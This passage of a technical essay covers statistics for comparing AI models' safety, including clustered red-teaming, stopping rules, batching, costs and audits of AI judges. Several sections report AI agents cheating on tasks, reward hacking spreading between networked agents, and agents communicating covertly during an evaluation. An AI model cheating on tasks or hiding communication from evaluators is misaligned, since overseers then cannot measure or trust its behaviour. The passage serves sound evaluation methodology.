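times as large as it would be for independent attempts. Statisticians call this the design effect, and the number of attempts divided by it is the effective sample size. With 20 attempts per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so 400 attempts by 20 people are worth about 83 independent ones. More attempts by the same people hardly help. However long they work, each person is worth at most 1/ρ independent attempts, or five in this case, so 20 people are never worth more than 100.

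Competition figures suggest that skill varies a lot. One set of results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, covers 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 red-teamers. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and the successes all came from 1,179 people, about a quarter of the group, who averaged 133 each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, so these figures don't give the correlation.

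The likelihood-ratio statistic treats every attempt as independent evidence. Suppose one group of 20 people attacks Model A and another group of 20 attacks Model B, with 20 attempts per person. A fails in 128 of 400 attempts (32%) and B in 72 of 400 (18%). The statistic is 10.6 and the threshold for a delta of 5% is 10.4, so the procedure stops and names B as safer. Dividing the statistic by the design effect reduces it to only 2.2. Two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time at this single check, because one group happened to be more skilled.

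Doing more runs with the same people makes the problem worse. The next table uses the bell-curve approximation to give the probability that the statistic is above the threshold at one moment. It assumes that the two models are equally safe and that each has its own group of 20 people.

| Attempts per person | Attempts on each model | Worth, as independent attempts | Probability of passing the threshold |
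|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 83 | 4% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 93 | 15% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 96 | 28% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 98 | 43% |

If runs were independent and the two models were tied, the chance of the procedure ever stopping would be at most 5%. An evaluator who checks after every attempt has even more chances to stop wrongly than the table shows. If testing goes on long enough, the procedure almost always names a model, but its choice depends on which group of people was better at breaking models.

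### Few scenarios and many runs

Automated tests have the same weakness when they run a small number of scenarios many times. Gray Swan's tracker, which began in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

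A score of 8.0% could mean that Neon cheats in about one run in twelve whatever the scenario. It could also mean that Neon always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. A score of 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which Astra cheats one time in five. The average is the same in either case, but it supports different conclusions. With S scenarios and R runs of each, the variance of a model's score is

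B/S + W/(SR),

where B is the variance of the failure rate between scenarios and W is the average variance within a scenario. Repeating the runs reduces only the second term.

The first term drops out if the evaluator doesn't want to generalise beyond these 25 scenarios. If the evaluator also picks one of the 25 at random for every run, the results are independent in the sense that track-and-stop requires, so its limit on wrong verdicts applies in full to the average over those scenarios. An evaluator could treat each scenario on each model as a separate arm, but the threshold would then be high because it adds a term for each arm. Fifty arms with five runs each would need about 78 units of evidence. Using identical batches, each with one run of every scenario on both models, avoids this high threshold.

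The first term usually matters most for a claim about new scenarios. If all of Neon's cheating occurs in two scenarios, the standard error of its score is about 5.5 points, and its 7.2-point deficit against Astra is too small to show that it would cheat more in new scenarios. In that extreme case, the evaluator would need at least about 75 scenarios on average to reach a verdict with delta at 5%. If the cheating is spread evenly, the gap is already nearly three standard errors after 125 runs of each model.

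Larger gaps support conclusions about new tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, 62 points more than Astra. Even if Flash always cheated in some scenarios and never in the rest, the standard error would be about 10 points. It would be about 15 points if scenarios in the same environment were so alike that only the 11 environments counted. The gap is at least four times as large as either figure. The tracker is therefore good evidence that Flash would also cheat more than Astra on new tasks of a similar kind, but the totals alone don't settle how Neon would compare with Astra.

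Even a very large number of runs may not solve this problem. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models carry out 44 harmful behaviours, or about 82,000 attempts per model. If the attempts were divided evenly among the behaviours, and the results of attempts at the same behaviour had a correlation of only 0.05, each model's 82,000 attempts would support a claim about new behaviours only as well as about 870 independent attempts.

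Questions in ordinary benchmarks can also be related to one another. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked whether MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, was large enough to separate neighbouring models in its top ten. It required an 80% chance of detecting the observed difference at the 5% significance level. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs fell short when the calculation treated questions as independent, and six did when it allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject. Fogliato (2023) describes a similar problem in face recognition, where the usual error margins are unsuitable because they assume independent comparisons, but one photograph can appear in many of them. In a safety test, the repeated item might be one jailbreak inserted into hundreds of requests.

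### Contact between runs

Runs can also influence one another directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks they could pass by cheating, and some could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% cheated, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

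Contact between agents therefore changes the failure rate as well as making results more alike. An agent that usually behaves well alone may behave badly among others, so testing isolated agents and testing connected ones are different evaluations. If the agents in a network of 256 can see each other's work, the whole network is closer to one run than to 256. Suppose 20% of the agents cheat in a network built on one model and 5% in a network built on another. If each agent is counted as a separate run, the statistic is 14.0, which exceeds the threshold of 9.9, and the procedure stops. But the evaluator has seen only one network of each model, and a single early instance of cheating that happened to spread could explain the whole difference.

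Agents can communicate without the evaluator's knowledge. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating during an evaluation (see also Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Evaluators should therefore check for shared files, accounts and message channels before treating parallel runs as independent. If they find after the runs that agents were in contact, they should count all the agents that could have exchanged information as one group.

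### Counting clusters instead of runs

A *cluster* is a group of runs that share something likely to make their results alike, such as a person, a scenario or a network. The simplest remedy is to reduce each cluster to a single number before calculating the evidence. If each red-teamer attacks both models, in random order, the number is the difference between the two models' failure rates against that person. The rule for identical batches then applies with people in place of batches, and the evaluator checks the threshold after each person finishes.

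Having the same people attack both models also removes differences in general skill from the comparison. Suppose the models fail 30% and 20% of the time, each person makes 20 attempts on each model, and the correlation within a person is again 0.2. Suppose also that three-quarters of that correlation comes from general skill and the rest from being better at breaking one particular model. The difference between a person's success rates on the two models then has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points across people, and the batch rule stops after about 31 people. If each model had its own red-teamers, the evaluator would need about 85 per model, or 170 in all.

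This rule relies on an estimate of how much people differ, which is unreliable with only a few people. A cruder method records only which model each person broke more often. Each person without a tie counts as one result under the stopping rule for pairs, and at a delta of 5%, seven people in a row who find the same model easier to break are enough for a verdict. The method ignores the size of each difference, so its verdict can favor the model that most people find harder to break even when that model has the higher average failure rate.

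New people and new scenarios are usually worth more than extra runs of the old ones, but they also cost more. If recruiting a person costs C and each attempt costs c, the cheapest number of attempts per person is

√(C(1 − ρ)/(cρ)).

If it costs $500 to recruit and brief someone and $25 per attempt, and the correlation is 0.2, the best number of attempts per person is about nine. Getting as much information as one independent attempt provides then costs about $209, compared with $240 at 20 attempts per person and $525 at one. For scenarios, C is the cost of writing a new one. An automated run may cost cents while a good scenario takes days to write, so the formula can justify many repeats of each scenario, but repeats don't show how the models behave in scenarios that nobody has written.

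## When the cost of a run is not a fixed, separate price

The lowest-cost guarantee also depends on how the evaluator pays. Kanarios and colleagues assume that each run has its own price, which doesn't depend on the result and lies between a positive minimum and a fixed maximum. They also assume the evaluator sees each result before choosing the next run. Real evaluations often break these assumptions. Laboratories pay once to build a test environment, unsafe runs can last longer than safe ones, results can arrive late, and a person may have to check the verdicts of a cheap judge.

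### Costs that the evaluator pays once

Suppose a laboratory can run the same agentic task in two ways. Staff can prepare each run by hand for $400, or engineers can build an automated environment for $30,000, after which each run costs $100. Both ways measure the same failure rate. The square-root rule uses only the price of one more run, so it always favours the automated environment, even though that option costs less overall only if the comparison needs more than 100 runs.

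| True failure rates | Least average number of runs | Cost by hand | Cost with the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 52 | $21,000 | $35,000 |
| 30% and 20% | 400 | $160,000 | $70,000 |

The evaluator doesn't know beforehand which row applies. A cautious solution is to prepare the first 100 runs by hand and build the environment only if there is still no verdict. In the worst case, the verdict comes just after the environment is finished, and the bill is about $70,000 instead of $40,000, or 1.75 times the cost of the better choice.

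Some set-up costs are unavoidable. If the risk score includes red-teaming, the evaluator has to pay to hire red-teamers. This fee doesn't change the best split, because it is the same however many sessions follow. But an evaluator who estimates prices from past spending, as Kanarios and colleagues do, can easily count the fee as part of the price of a session. Suppose hiring costs $20,000 in the earlier example, where the weights were 0.6 for prompts, 0.3 for agentic runs and 0.1 for red-teaming. If the evaluator spreads the fee over the sessions, the rule allocates about 21 red-teaming sessions instead of 28. Making up the lost precision with other runs adds about $2,500 to the total cost.

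When the fee is large, an evaluator may also want to drop red-teaming, which has only a tenth of the weight. That would cut the minimum bill from $46,700 to $35,600. The saving isn't larger because the gap between the rescaled scores is only 3.3 points instead of 6. But dropping red-teaming could change which model is judged safer. Model B is safer in that example with or without red-teaming. If B failed in 90% of red-teaming sessions instead of 20%, A would have the lower risk score under the original weights, 17% against 18%, but an evaluator who had dropped red-teaming would still choose B.

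The evaluator can skip an evaluation without changing the question only if its result couldn't change which model scores higher. For example, red-teaming with a weight of 10% can shift the gap between the scores by at most 10 points, so it can't reverse a lead of more than 10 points on the other evaluations at their original weights.

### Prices that depend on the result

Suppose a safe agentic run takes one hour, an unsafe one takes five, and an hour costs $20. A model that is unsafe in 30% of runs then costs $44 a run on average, and one that is unsafe in 10% costs $28. This breaks the assumption that price and result are independent, but it does little harm. The evaluator chooses each run before knowing its price or result, so the average bill is still the average price times the average number of runs, summed over the arms. Using the average prices in the square-root rule gives the safer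 model about 25% more runs. The limit on wrong verdicts also holds, provided every run continues to its end.

A time limit is more dangerous because it can hide failures that develop slowly. It does save money and keep prices below a fixed maximum, as the proof requires. In the next example, the evaluator stops every run after two hours.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without a time limit | 30% | 20% |
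| Share of failures that occur within two hours | one third | nine tenths |
| Failure rate with the time limit | 10% | 18% |

Track-and-stop would name A as safer after about 1,650 runs, although A fails more often when it has time to finish. Lowering delta wouldn't help, because A does fail less often in the first two hours. The evaluator could report that two-hour result, but it would not apply to agents that work for a whole day.

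To estimate the full failure rates without finishing every long run, the evaluator can continue a random fifth of the unfinished runs and count each failure among them five times. In 1,000 runs of A, about 100 fail early and 900 reach the limit. Of the 180 that continue, about 40 fail, so the estimate is 100 + 5 × 40 = 300 failures, or 30%. The choice has to be random, because continuing only the runs that look suspicious and counting their failures five times would overstate the failure rate. As with importance sampling, the weighted results need a different stopping threshold.

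### Waiting for results

If each run takes five hours, a comparison of 1,000 runs done one after another would take about seven months. Running many at once is faster, but the evaluator can then adjust the split only between batches.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) show in *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* that three batches are enough on average as delta approaches zero. Their method starts with a few runs of every arm. It uses the results to estimate how many runs are needed and how best to split them among the arms, then does those runs, usually in two batches so that it can correct the split. It then calculates the likelihood-ratio statistic. If the statistic is too low, the method runs every arm a much larger number of times and names the leader.

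As delta shrinks toward zero, this batched method needs no more runs than track-and-stop, but in simulations it needed many more, even with delta at one in ten million. In one set of problems, track-and-stop used 2,943 runs on average, while the batched method used 6,334 in 3.6 batches. In another set, the averages were 1,256 and 4,218. At five hours a run, the 2,943 runs would take about 20 months one after another, and the 3.6 batches would take about 18 hours if the laboratory had enough computers. The time saved is limited, because *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) proves that any method efficient in its number of runs needs a minimum number of batches, which depends on the problem.

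Batching wastes fewer runs when the comparison is between two models, because the evaluator can fix a nearly optimal split in advance. The only loss comes from checking the evidence less often. If the evidence reaches the threshold mid-batch, the remaining runs are wasted, about half a batch on average.

The evaluator can weigh that waste against the cost of waiting. If N is the average number of runs needed, c the price of a run and D the cost of waiting for one batch, the best batch size is roughly

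√(2DN/c).

With failure rates of 30% and 20%, the stopping rule for pairs needs about 950 runs on average. Suppose each run costs $10 and the five-hour wait for each batch costs the laboratory $500. The best batch size is about 300 runs, for a total cost of about $12,800. Testing one pair at a time would cost about $247,000, nearly all of it for waiting. An evaluator who can't guess how many runs the rule will need can start with a small batch and make each new batch as large as all the earlier ones combined. This takes few batches and at most doubles the number of runs.

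*Fixed-Confidence Best Arm Identification with Decreasing Variance* (Roychowdhury, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) also counts calendar time, minimising the number of rounds that pass plus a constant times the number of samples. Its example is a group of product reviewers whose opinions become more reliable as they use the product, so waiting can help because early samples are noisy. One of its methods samples at regular intervals, which are longer when samples cost more, and gives later results more weight. In simulations, this method took longer than two standard methods but had a lower total cost. In most safety tests, a run is no more informative next week than today, so there is no reason to delay it.

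Parallel runs create another problem when unsafe runs take longer than safe ones. Suppose two models each fail 20% of the time, and the evaluator starts 100 runs of each at once. Safe runs take an hour. B's unsafe runs also take an hour, but A's take five. After two hours, the evaluator has 80 results for A with no failures and 100 results for B with 20 failures. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 12.7 and the threshold for a delta of 5% is 8.9, so the evaluator stops and names A as safer. The evaluator can prevent this mistake by waiting for the whole batch, or by counting results in the order in which the runs started and ignoring everything after the first unfinished run.

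### Cheap judges and human audits

The price model also assumes that paying for a run reveals its result. In many safety tests, that price buys only an AI judge's opinion, and the evaluator has to pay a person to learn whether the judge was right. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*) studies this arrangement. Its experiments compare systems for work such as customer support and are not safety tests, but the statistical problem is the same. Its example prices are $0.01 for a judge's score and $0.20 for a human audit.

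The judge's scores, called proxy scores, can't identify the best system alone if the judge may be biased in different ways towards different systems. The proof uses two systems whose proxy scores are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first system's true quality is 0.2 when its proxy score is 0 and 1 when its proxy score is 1, an average of 0.6. The second system's true quality is 0 and 0.8 for the same scores, an average of 0.4. If the two systems traded places, the proxy scores would have the same distribution. Any method that relies only on these scores must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, however many scores it collects.

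Human audits solve this problem, but they create another if people audit mainly the cases that stand out. Suppose an AI judge grades 1,000 replies from one model and flags 100 as unsafe. People check all 100 and find that 60 are unsafe. They also check 90 of the other 900, chosen at random, and find that 9 are unsafe. The plain average of the audits is 69 out of 190, or 36%. This is far too high an estimate of the model's unsafe rate, because flagged replies make up more than half of the audits but only a tenth of all replies.

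*Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects the average in the same way as for the unfinished runs. The 60 unsafe replies among those flagged count once each, and the 9 others, which had a one-in-ten chance of an audit, count ten times each. The estimate is (60 + 90)/1,000, or 15%. Ao and colleagues apply the weights to the judge's errors instead, so that the estimate also uses the scores of replies that nobody audited. Each reply contributes

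F + (A/π)(Y − F),

where F is the judge's score, Y the human verdict, A is 1 for an audited reply and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of an audit. In the example, the judge's 100 flags minus 40 false alarms plus 10 × 9 missed failures again make 150. The average stays right even if the judge's standards drift during the test, because each audit corrects the score that the judge gave at the time.

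The evaluator has to record π for every reply and keep it above a positive minimum. A low minimum saves money on audits but makes individual corrections very large. Ao and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons of four systems with a minimum of 5%, using intervals that allow for the worst case. None produced a verdict within 2,000 rounds. The intervals were still about 11 units wide on average, even though scores can only lie between 0 and 1.

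Slow reviewers widen the intervals further, because their missing verdicts could favor either model. With 50 audits outstanding among 1,000 replies and a minimum audit probability of 10%, the allowance for missing verdicts is 50/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.5 in each direction. Sending more cases to busy reviewers can therefore delay the result of the comparison.

### Sharing human labels and choosing when to buy them

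Sometimes one human label can grade several systems. If a person decides what a customer was asking for, that answer shows which systems understood the request. Suppose a run costs r, a label costs L, and each labelled result supplies h units of evidence about one system. In an example where the evaluator needs one unit of evidence about each of two systems, the characteristic cost is

separate labels: 2(r + L)/h

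shared label: (2r + L)/h.

At $10 a run and $100 a label, sharing each label between the two models cuts the cost by 45%. The saving approaches half as labels become more expensive. It doesn't require the models' results to be correlated, unlike the benefit of giving them the same tasks.

Many safety judgements can't be shared in this way. A person can decide once whether a request is harmful and use that label for every model that receives it, but each reply has to be checked separately for working instructions.

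Deciding whether to audit after seeing the proxy score also lowers the characteristic cost. In another example, half the cases are of a type where an audit gives ten units of evidence against one alternative world, and the other half are of a type where it gives one unit against a different alternative. The evaluator needs one unit against each, so two cases, one of each type, are enough on average. An evaluator who can tell the types apart audits 10% of the first type and all of the second, which takes 1.1 audits on average. An evaluator who must use the same audit rate for both types has to audit both cases, which takes 2.

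Ao and colleagues combine both ideas in a method that chooses which systems to run on each case and then whether to buy a label. They prove that its cost approaches the minimum as delta shrinks. The next table gives average costs over 1,000 simulated comparisons of three systems, with delta at 5% and prices of 1 per run and 10 per label.

| Method | Independent results | Correlated results |
|---|---|---|
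| Joint method | 4,585 | 2,287 |
| One system per case | 5,145 | 5,176 |
| Audit rate fixed before seeing the case | 5,312 | 2,517 |
| All three systems on every case | 4,316 | 2,245 |

The error rate was 3% to 5% for each method. Sharing labels and choosing audits late both saved money, but running all three systems on every case still cost less than the joint method, because some of the joint method's spending goes to learning the best allocation. With independent results, the joint method became cheaper only at smaller values of delta.

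A more serious weakness of the joint method is that it needs a list of possible descriptions of how the systems and the judge behave, one of which must be exactly right. When Ao and colleagues shifted some of the probabilities by 2.5 percentage points, without changing any system's average score, the method chose the wrong system in 433 of 1,000 simulations. A method they tested that needs no such list made one mistake in 90,000 simulations, but it bought a label for every case, and about 13% of the simulations had no verdict after 20,000 rounds.

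An experiment with real customer messages suggests a simpler way to save, which is to label only the queries on which the systems disagree. Ao and colleagues gave 385 banking queries to four systems, made by pairing each of two AI models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, with two prompts. The systems correctly identified what the customer wanted between 86% and 95% of the time. All four gave the same answer to 338 queries. Labeling those queries can't change the comparison, because on each one the systems are either all correct or all wrong.

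| Way of choosing queries to label | Average number of labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 385 | 222 | 237.5 |
| At random from the 47 with different answers | 28 | 43.1 |
| Adaptively from those 47 | 24 | 39.4 |

The costs are in units of one label and include 15.4 units for running the systems. Every method chose a system within one percentage point of the best on these queries. Skipping the queries on which all the systems agreed reduced the cost by 82%, and choosing adaptively among the rest saved only another 9%. A safety evaluator could skip prompts that both models clearly refuse. If both comply, people still need to check the replies, because one reply may be much more harmful than the other.

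The savings were much smaller when each human judgement applied to only one pair of answers. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which people compare two replies, using the proxy scores to choose which judgements to buy cut the cost by 3%.
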